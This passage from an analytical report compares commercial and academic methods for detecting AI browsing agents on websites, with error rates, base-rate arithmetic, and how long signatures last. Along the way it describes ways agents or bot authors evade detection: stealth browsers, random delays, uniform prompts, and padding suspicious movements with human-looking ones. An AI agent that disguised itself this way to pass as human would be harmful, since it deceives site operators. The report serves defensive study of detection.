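The 98.2 percent figure is for scripts, not screenshot-driven agents. It is still relevant because a harness that clicks through Playwright can produce the same jump. But an agent's visit also includes pauses, scrolling and a choice of targets, which these isolated movements lack. cside says the model flagged an AI agent in an earlier test but doesn't give a rate.

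In a second test, cside compared 54 sessions from browserless.io, a service that rents out remote browsers, with 529 human sessions. The service's "humanlike" mode moves the pointer along curves. cside detected all 54 browserless.io sessions and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the human ones. With so few sessions, the true detection rate could be as low as about 95 percent. cside attributes the result to the cursor model in one passage and to a "combined system" in another, so signals other than pointer movement may have contributed.

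cside gives a human false-positive rate of 0.6 percent at the model's threshold and describes its figures as a per-movement view. If the rate applies to each movement and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a visit with 100 movements is

1 − 0.994^100 = 45 percent

cside therefore waits for several suspicious movements in a row before it acts. Three in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, but one person's movements resemble each other. Someone with a hand tremor or an unusual trackpad might trigger the model again and again.

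cside's *Detect AI agents by behavior* (2026) adds scrolling, typing rhythm, pauses for the model's reasoning, and a test for AI-written text. It gives figures only for the cursor model. The missing evidence matters most for the pauses, the sign most directly connected to an AI model. cside claims they differ from human thinking time even when an agent adds delays. In the Oxford experiment, random delays made a classifier that hadn't trained on them much worse at telling models apart, which gives some reason to doubt cside's claim.

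### Precursor and Akamai's model

Cloudflare's Precursor, released the same month, scores a visitor over a whole session. Elmore and Wolters explain that a script Cloudflare adds to the customer's pages records pointer movement, keyboard timing, focus changes and page visibility. The script sends the data at regular intervals to Cloudflare's servers, which check whether the signals are consistent with each other, for example whether key events occur only while a text field has focus. Refreshing the page doesn't reset a visitor's record.

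The script records the timing of a visitor's key presses but not which keys they press. This protects privacy, but it means Precursor couldn't use a sign such as ChatGPT agent pressing Ctrl+V on a supposed Mac unless Cloudflare obtained the keys some other way.

Elmore and Wolters illustrate the product with a mouse automation library whose pointer moves in straight lines at constant speed and keeps returning to the same origin. This example is weak evidence about agents whose pointers jump, because they have no path or speed to measure. The announcement doesn't name any AI agents that Cloudflare tested or give detection or false-positive rates.

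In August 2026, Akamai described a method better suited to sparse pointer data. The company trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to process mouse events somewhat like words in a sentence. The model learns how each event relates to the others, so it can work with a short sequence.

Akamai reports that agents' sessions often had gaps of 2 to 3 seconds between mouse events, which it attributes to the agents' "thinking". The complete agents timed on OSWorld took about 6 to 38 seconds per round. Simpler tasks or faster models could explain Akamai's shorter gaps, but a website that looked only for gaps of 2 to 3 seconds would miss many slower agents. Akamai expects its classifier to perform better if it also receives the average and standard deviation of the gaps.

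### RAD-S1 and its six rivals

Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting deepfakes, launched RAD-S1 on October 29, 2026. The model labels each website session as human or agent. The company's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, divides agents into three groups in an interview with Zorz (2026), *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*. Declared agents identify themselves. Undeclared agents don't, but leave the usual traces of automation software. Disguised agents alter their identity or browser fingerprint to pass as ordinary visitors.

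Resemble AI's *Benchmarks for Deepfake Detection and Watermarking* compares the share of agent sessions that RAD-S1 identified with the shares identified by Cloudflare Turnstile, BotD, F5, Google reCAPTCHA, Akamai and Vercel BotID.

| Agent sessions | RAD-S1 | Six other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | At least 98.7% | 94.8% to at least 99.3% |
| Disguised | At least 98.8% | 3.1% to 14.8% |
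| Camoufox, a modified Firefox | At least 96.8% | 0% to 6.6% |
| Patchright, a modified Chromium | At least 92.6% | 0% to 5.9% |
| Playwright with its traces hidden | At least 92.7% | 0% to 10.2% |
| A bot takes over a clean browser session | At least 96.7% | 4.0% to 50.2% |

Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that Resemble hasn't published the number of visits, the agents it tested, or how often RAD-S1 mistakes a person for an agent. The missing false-positive rate is the most serious gap, because a program that labeled every visitor an agent would score 100 percent on this test. Resemble publishes false-positive rates for its deepfake detectors on the same web page, so it doesn't omit them as a general policy.

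All four minimums for the individual disguises are below the overall result of 98.8 percent, but the figures could still be consistent if each "at least" marks the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. If a detector misses none of *n* visits, one common formula puts that lower end at *n*/(*n* + 3.84). The four minimums would then correspond to about 116, 48, 49 and 113 visits. For the total of 326 visits, the formula gives 98.8 percent, the same as Resemble's headline figure.

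This would mean that RAD-S1 caught every disguised agent in a fairly small test, but the calculation is only a guess at Resemble's method. One rival's score of 50.2 percent on session takeovers casts doubt on it, since no whole number of detections out of 113 gives that percentage. Perhaps Resemble scored some tools on different numbers of visits, although it describes the visits as the same. Resemble could settle this by publishing the counts.

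The comparison also doesn't show how much of RAD-S1's success comes from behavior, because the model uses browser details, request headers and automation flags as well as pointer movement, click timing, scrolling, touch and typing rhythm. Testing it without the behavioral signals would show how much they contribute. Resemble tested Cloudflare's Turnstile, not Precursor, Cloudflare's session-long behavioral detection, so the result doesn't show whether RAD-S1 outperforms Precursor.

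### Which claims concern a screenshot agent's behavior?

| Company | What it tested or described | Main evidence | Published human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ, as told by Seer Interactive | One Operator session | Browser, system and other attributes | None, apart from the search of older records |
| Stytch | Operator, Anthropic's computer use, Open Operator | Network and browser | None |
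| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT agent, Genspark, Manus | Pointer positions for ChatGPT agent; page elements and an extension for the others | None |
| Fingerprint | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini assistants | Network addresses and DNS | None |
| cside | Playwright, pointer libraries, browserless.io | Pointer movement | 0.6%, or about 1% in one test |
| Cloudflare | A mouse automation library | Behavior over a session | None |
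| Resemble AI | Unnamed agents | Behavior and browser attributes | None |

Only HUMAN's recording shows the behavior of a named agent that works from screenshots, and it covers one short task. Other companies may have similar unpublished evidence. Their published material is mostly about ordinary automation software or signs unrelated to how an agent uses a page.

### When most flags are wrong

A missing false-positive rate matters because agents are still a small share of visitors. In *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, HUMAN's chief executive told MediaPost that about 2 percent of the traffic the company observed came from agents. If a website had a million sessions, 2 percent from agents and the rest from people, a detector that caught 99 percent of agents and flagged 1 percent of people would flag 19,800 agent sessions and 9,800 human ones.

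| Share of agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,800 of 20,000 | 9,800 of 980,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,900 of 10,000 | 9,900 of 990,000 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 1,980 of 2,000 | 9,980 of 998,000 | 17% |

If a detector catches 99 percent of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, a third of the sessions it flags are human when agents make up 2 percent of traffic, and five out of six are when agents make up 0.2 percent. In a million sessions at the lower share, raising recall to 100 percent would add only 20 correct flags, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would remove almost 9,000 wrong ones.

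A shop can probably tolerate these errors if it only leaves flagged visits out of its statistics, but it would lose customers if it refused orders from flagged visitors. cside advises clients to combine several signals and add extra checks for uncertain visitors before blocking anyone.

### Agents without a name, and bots with a false one

Websites have to rely heavily on inference because most agents don't identify themselves reliably. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, examined agents on its customers' websites between July and September 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7 percent of the agent sessions Arkose considered legitimate included no verified disclosure of identity. Meta's personal agent Muse, for example, appeared as an ordinary Chrome browser.

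Arkose could count only the sessions it had labeled as agents. Any people it mistook for agents would count as undeclared agents, but this would barely change the result. Even if a third of the labeled sessions were human, more than 96 percent of the real agent sessions would still have lacked verified identification. Any undeclared agents that Arkose missed would make the true share higher.

DataDome (2026), another detection company, said in February that 80 percent of agents don't properly identify themselves. That figure includes agents that give a name in their user-agent string but offer no way to verify it, such as a published range of network addresses or a cryptographic signature.

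A bot's name is easy to fake when no one verifies it. In its February 2026 traffic, DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta-externalagent and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. It also found that nearly 2.4 percent of requests claiming to come from PerplexityBot were fraudulent. These names belong mostly to software that fetches pages, so the figures don't show how often bots imitate the clicks and scrolls of a screenshot-driven agent.

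Fake agent visits can outnumber real ones. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Cequence, which found that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent during one week in October. The visits came from attackers trying stolen passwords, and they numbered about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. They could be identified from their behavior without any analysis of pointer paths, because every visit went to the sign-in page and failed.

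Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a single actor that posed as 32 different AI bots. A website that admits any visitor claiming to be a trusted agent would let such an actor in, but blocking every visitor that claims to be an agent would also turn away agents working for genuine customers.

### What vendors can measure that universities can't

Vendors' traffic includes groups missing from the university experiments, such as phone users, customers with password managers and people who rely on assistive technology. It also covers thousands of websites, which matters because the university classifiers did much worse when the website or task changed.

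Vendors can also observe changes over time. In September 2026, Cequence noticed automated visits to a telecom company's website that looked like they came from ordinary desktop browsers. When a new browser version came out, the telecom's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, while the automated traffic switched almost entirely within 48 hours. A single operator was evidently updating a large group of browsers at once. Detecting this pattern doesn't require behavioral data, but it does require many visits, so an experiment with a few fixed computers could not have found it.

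Nobody knows for certain which visitors in this traffic are human. University researchers know who is human in their studies because they recruited the people and started the agents themselves. A vendor usually has to rely on its own detector, and any agent the detector misses enters the data as a person. HUMAN Security acknowledges a related limit in its traffic figures, which cover only interactions it has verified, not all agent activity.

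CHEQ's search of older records suggests a partial test for false positives. Companies that stored behavioral data before late 2024 have recordings from when hardly any screenshot-driven agents were available to the public. If a company ran its current detector on those visits, nearly every visitor it labeled an AI agent would be a person or an ordinary bot. Reviewing a sample of the flagged visits could separate the people from the bots and give a false-positive rate for a far more varied group than 56 students.

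### Why the methods stay secret

cside states that it deliberately leaves out the features its model uses, its thresholds and anything else that a bot's author could use to avoid detection. Cloudflare obscures Precursor's code and assembles it anew for each page. Their reason is sound, since the developer of a bot who knew that a detector required three suspicious movements in a row could insert a human-looking one after every second movement.

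WebDecoy's FCaptcha is open source, so readers can examine how it works, but they can't examine its performance. cside's figures give some idea of how well its model performs without showing the method behind it.

A company can keep its detection methods secret and still publish its results. The number of people tested, their devices and the false-positive rate would be of little use to an attacker. Detection rates for particular disguises are more sensitive because they show which disguise works best, but Resemble published them.

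An independent laboratory could test the products without learning how they work. It would send people and agents to websites that use each product, then compare the product's labels with its own records of who made each visit. The vendors would have to fix their settings in advance and not know which visits belonged to the test. The laboratory could then publish error rates for people and for each agent, along with the number of participants and sessions.

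## How long the signatures last

A detector's error rates hold only while agents keep behaving as they did during the test. How soon a signature disappears depends largely on its cause. Pointer jumps, pasted text and key delays come from the harness, so a developer can change them in a single update. Pauses and stepwise scrolling come from the agent loop and change as models get faster or read pages differently. What an agent clicks, and in what order, depends mainly on the model and its prompt.

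### A classifier meets a new harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well a classifier identifies the model when the harness changes. They ran six of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in both Midscene.js and Browser Use on two task sets. The table gives the macro-F1 scores. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

| Task set | Harness in training | Tested in Midscene.js | Tested in Browser Use |
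|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Midscene.js | 0.812 | 0.099 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Browser Use | 0.104 | 0.795 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Both | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| WebShop | Midscene.js | 0.827 | 0.164 |
| WebShop | Browser Use | 0.214 | 0.807 |
| WebShop | Both | 0.808 | 0.738 |

A classifier trained on one harness was useless on the other, with macro-F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.21. The lowest scores are worse than guessing, probably because the classifier gave most of the unfamiliar sessions the same few labels. Choosing labels at random from only three of the six models would give a macro-F1 of 0.11.

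Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81, which is 0.02 to 0.07 lower than for a classifier trained only on the harness it was tested on. The team didn't test the mixed classifier on a third harness, and nothing in these results suggests that it would do well there. A website would need recordings from every harness it wanted to cover.

The experiment changed both what the model sees and how the harness carries out its actions. Midscene.js shows the model only screenshots, while Browser Use also gives it the page's HTML text. Either change could have broken the classifier. Changing the inference engine affected the classifier much less, although the team tried that with only three models.

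Two studies of other kinds of agents disagree somewhat about how much a harness affects the model's choices. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), on coding agents, argues that a harness changes both what an observer sees and what the model does, so a fingerprint may not carry over to another harness. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), on AI agents that attack decoy computer systems, found that the harness seems to influence the agents' choices less than the model does. If that also holds for browsing, a classifier that uses only choices, such as which links the agent opens, might lose less accuracy under a new harness than one that uses timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues report cross-harness scores only for all features together, so this is still untested.

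### Changes that researchers have observed

Wang and colleagues found that the fingerprints of most of the five commercial agents in FP-Agent stayed stable during the study. The main exception was ChatGPT agent, which produced seven different browser fingerprints. The most common one accounted for only 64 percent of its runs. The fingerprints differed in details such as the browser's list of plugins, which was sometimes empty.

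The team thinks OpenAI probably changed the agent's implementation, but a pool of servers with different settings could have had the same effect. Session dates could help distinguish these explanations, because an update should make old fingerprints disappear, while a pool would keep producing all of them.

ChatGPT agent pasted with Ctrl+V no matter which operating system its browser reported, so this habit was more stable than the browser fingerprint. Some network traits may also depend on the machine. In MARK, the order in which browsers offered encryption methods split the agents into two groups. Kang and colleagues think the order depends on the computer's hardware. If so, moving an agent to another server could change it.

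Comparing studies gives a little evidence over a longer period. Castle found earlier that Comet clicked without any `mousemove` event, but Wang and colleagues later recorded one before each click. Perplexity may have updated Comet, or the two teams' recording methods may have differed. A rule that flagged only clicks with no `mousemove` would have missed Comet in the later study, but a broader rule that flagged clicks with no path to the target would have detected it in both.

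### Stealth has focused on the browser

Some developers already try to make their agents hard to recognize. Castle reports that Browserbase and Skyvern advertise stealth, and that Skyvern's cloud service connected through residential IP addresses in the United States. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern also changed the time zone and screen size its browser reported. But Skyvern still jumped the pointer to each target and pressed keys for only the last 20 characters of a long text.

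These efforts address the browser and network traits that websites have checked for years. If websites come to rely on behavior, developers will have more reason to change how their agents behave too. Software can imitate human input, and Wang and colleagues expect the signs they describe to weaken as agents get better at this imitation.

Hiding a single sign may not be enough to avoid detection. Choudhary and colleagues trained detectors on every possible set of five out of 17 behavioral features. The detectors for 1,168 of these 6,188 sets caught every agent session in testing, including 1,274 sessions in which the team had disguised the pointer movement. This result may be partly due to seven yes-or-no features that the team added to every set, such as whether the browser reports being under automated control.

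Most of the useful features came from Playwright, the software that carried out the agent's actions, so one change to the harness might remove several of them at once.

Choudhary and colleagues also designed four features to capture the pauses during model inference. They could drop all four without missing an agent, because Playwright's traces were enough to identify them. This doesn't show whether pauses could identify agents if those traces disappeared.

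### Faster models and longer bursts

Faster inference shortens the pauses but doesn't remove them. In the earlier example from OSWorld, one round took 15.6 seconds, of which 13.1 went to the model and 2.0 to a fixed wait. If the model were ten times faster, the round would take

2.0 + 0.3 + 1.3 + 0.2 = 3.8 seconds

The fixed wait would grow from 13 percent of the pause to more than half. The pause would then reflect the harness more and the model less, and be harder to distinguish from an ordinary human pause.

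An agent pauses less often when it runs several actions after one model call. OpenAI's earlier computer-use model evidently returned one action at a time. In *How to enable multi-action response with CUA model?*, a post on the company's developer forum, a developer asked how to avoid making separate requests to type a name and press Enter. Current models can return both actions in one list.

Suppose a form has 12 fields and each needs a click and some typing, for a total of 24 actions. An agent that performs one action per round leaves 23 pauses between them. An agent that performs six per round leaves three, and one that fills in the whole form after a single model call leaves none. Filling in the form within a second or two would be clear evidence of software but weak evidence of an AI agent, because an ordinary script does the same thing.

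The code-execution setup that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra makes such long bursts possible. The model's program can also react to a change on the page without waiting for the model, so a quick response to an unexpected notice would no longer suggest a person. For now, OpenAI tells the model in its sample instructions to check the screen after a short group of actions, so agents built from the samples should still pause regularly.

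### Agents that skip the scrolling or the page

Stepwise scrolling lasts only as long as the agent has to find things by looking. In the desktop version of OpenAI's code-execution samples, the model's program controls the mouse and keyboard through PyAutoGUI and works with positions in a screenshot. In the browser version, the program has access to Playwright's page object, so it can select a button by name and let Playwright scroll straight to it. The same model could therefore scroll in steps on the desktop and jump in the browser, even though it receives screenshots in both.

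Other tools let an agent avoid the page. According to OpenAI's guide, developers can keep their own functions or tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside software. Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses a text editor and a command line alongside computer use. An agent with a command line can download a file from a website's server without moving a pointer, scrolling or pressing a key on the page.

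When agents use tools built for them instead of clicking through pages, a website loses its behavioral evidence but may need it less. If a shop offers a search tool for agents, any visitor who calls it is almost certainly using software. As more websites offer such tools, agents may browse mainly on sites that don't, including sites whose owners want to keep agents out.

### Why random delays didn't hide the model

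Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two ways of hiding which model an agent uses. The first was to add a random delay between actions. This sharply lowered the classifier's scores, but they largely recovered on all four task sets after the team retrained the classifier on delayed sessions.

Timing signatures can survive an added delay. A delay chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 5 seconds adds 2.5 seconds to the average interval and 5²/12, or about 2.1, to the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The table applies this to the illustrative intervals from the section on pauses.

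| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 3.6 s | 6.1 s | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 4.7 s | 7.2 s | 7.0 s | 7.1 s |

A classifier trained when the mean was about 4 seconds would make mistakes after the change. But the two models still differ almost as much as before, so a retrained classifier can learn new thresholds. It can also use signs that a delay doesn't affect, such as where the agent clicks. The delay also makes the user wait an extra 100 seconds for a task with 40 actions.

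### A fixed procedure for every model

The second test targeted the model's decisions. Four models shopped on Amazon through Browser Use with a prompt that told them to start with one short search, inspect the results in order, avoid revisiting pages and take one action at a time. Random guessing among the four models would score 0.25.

| Prompts in training | Original prompt in the test | Fixed procedure in the test |
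|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | Not reported | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The new prompt cut the classifier's macro-F1 by more than half, but retraining the classifier raised the score slightly above its original level. The prompt's procedure may have made each model more consistent from one session to the next. Taking one action at a time could also have made the models easier to tell apart, since every action then comes with its own pause. Models may also differ in how faithfully they follow the procedure, which would help identify them.

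The result covers only four models and one set of shopping tasks. Lugoloobi and colleagues also relied on the models to follow the instructions. They didn't test a harness that forces every model to act the same way, which might hide more of the signatures.

A new model version could disrupt a classifier much as a new prompt does. In the main Oxford experiment, grouping models into families hardly improved the scores, so a classifier trained on one version can't be expected to recognize its successor.

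### Three seconds to retrain, three days to record

Retraining would stay fast even with many more models. The Oxford classifier's fitting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of models, reaching about 3 seconds for 14 models. At that rate, 100 models would take less than half a minute.

Those 3 seconds don't include recording the sessions, which took about three days for the main experiment. The sessions also have to be recorded after the change, because earlier ones contain the old behavior, and they need correct labels. The recoveries in the delay and prompt tests were possible because the researchers ran the changed agents themselves and knew which model had produced each session.

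Website owners can do the same with any agent they can buy or download. The recordings with Browser Use cost the Oxford team another $680. But website owners can't run a private harness, and they may not know that an agent's operator has changed a prompt. A site's ordinary traffic has no reliable labels, and retraining the classifier on its own predictions would reinforce its mistakes.

Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors on people and simulated bots, without labeled agent sessions, then tested them on 1,025 Claude sessions. Two neural networks labeled 39.1 and 34.5 percent of the sessions as human, and a random forest labeled 30.0 percent that way. XGBoost caught every session, but the researchers attribute this to coincidences such as missing scroll events. When they added labeled agent sessions as a third class, the detectors they retrained caught every agent.

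The percentages may not apply to real websites, since the bots were simulated and the people were only solving CAPTCHAs. Still, they ranged from 0 to 39.1 percent across four detectors trained on the same kinds of visitors, so whether a detector recognized a new kind depended largely on luck.

### When a person and an agent share a session

Detectors usually give a whole session one label, but a person and an agent can take turns in the same browser. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore give the example of a shopper who browses a store and then lets an assistant handle the checkout. They report that visits monitored by Cloudflare often shift from human to agent behavior and back, and that suspicious behavior often starts partway through.

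Cloudflare's data come from 206 million evaluations on about 73,000 sites in one day, but Cloudflare doesn't report what share of sessions switched between a person and an agent. It used its own detector to label which parts of a session looked human. If the detector mistook a person for an agent for a minute, the session would seem to have switched to an agent and back.

Averages over a mixed session can be misleading. Suppose a person types 40 characters at the average pace of the FP-Agent students, then Browser Use types another 100. Counting one gap per character, the average time between keys is

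(40 × 120.43 + 100 × 5.31) / 140 = 38 milliseconds

That average is far too fast for a typical student and much too slow for Browser Use, so a classifier trained only on unmixed sessions has no examples of it.

Examining shorter stretches of the session would avoid this problem but leave less evidence in each. FP-Agent needed about three minutes of behavior to reach its best score. A single check at the start doesn't solve the problem either, because Operator asked its user to complete CAPTCHAs and could then continue in a session that a person had just verified.

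Some products change the page when their agent takes control. Castle found that Comet added a "Stop Comet Assistant" button, which the page could detect. Perplexity could remove or rename that button in any update.

None of the three university experiments recorded a session in which control passed between a person and an agent. Researchers could simulate one by joining part of a student's session to part of an agent's in the public FP-Agent data. That would at least show how quickly a classifier detects the switch.

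### Signed visits and the unsigned rest

An agent can also identify itself in a way that is hard to fake. In Web Bot Auth, an emerging system, the agent's operator signs requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. In the OpenAI request that Castle examined, the signature covered the website's name, the page's path, the type of request and the name of the signer, and it had an expiry time. Someone who copied the signature couldn't use it on another site or after it expired.

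The system is voluntary, and of the four agents Castle tested, only OpenAI's signed its requests. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part, and point out that participating agents can choose when to sign. Those four ran on the researchers' own computers, which may partly explain why they don't take part. A company can protect a secret key on its own servers, but a key inside a program that anyone can download is much easier to steal.

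People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a visitor is an agent. Behavior is one of the few remaining ways to tell unsigned agents from people, and Wang and colleagues propose FP-Agent as a fallback for this traffic. Detection may get harder over time, because operators with nothing to hide have the most reason to sign, which would leave a larger share of disguised agents among the unsigned visits.

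A signature identifies the operator but doesn't reveal what the agent's user wants. As Castle notes, the same signed agent could complete a purchase or try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's "Verified" status therefore requires the operator not to abuse the trust it has earned, as well as to identify itself honestly.

Signed visits could also supply some of the labeled recordings that retraining requires. A website would know which company's agent produced each recording and could notice when that agent's behavior changed. The recordings would help with unsigned visits only if those visits came from the same harness.

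### What would remove each sign

| Sign | Main cause | What would remove or weaken it | Evidence on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer jumps and missing hover | Harness | Gradual pointer movement | Present in all seven FP-Agent products; Castle and Wang and colleagues recorded Comet's clicks differently |
| Clicks on a regular grid | Harness, through scaled-down screenshots | Full-size screenshots | Five clicks by ChatGPT agent; no repeat test |
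| Pasting or filling a field directly | Harness | Another method of text entry | Claude's extension changed its method on request; two studies recorded Skyvern differently |
| Key delays | Harness and browser | A new setting or a busier page | Consistent within FP-Agent; no test of later versions |
| Untrusted events | Harness | Input sent through the browser or operating system | No test over time |
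| Pauses between rounds | Agent loop and model speed | Faster models shorten them; more actions per round make them rarer | Random delays lowered the scores until retraining |
| Stepwise scrolling | Agent loop | Selecting elements through the page's structure, or using a tool instead of the page | No test over time |
| Choice and order of clicks | Model, prompt and task | A new model or prompt | Macro-F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443 with a new prompt and reached 0.955 after retraining |
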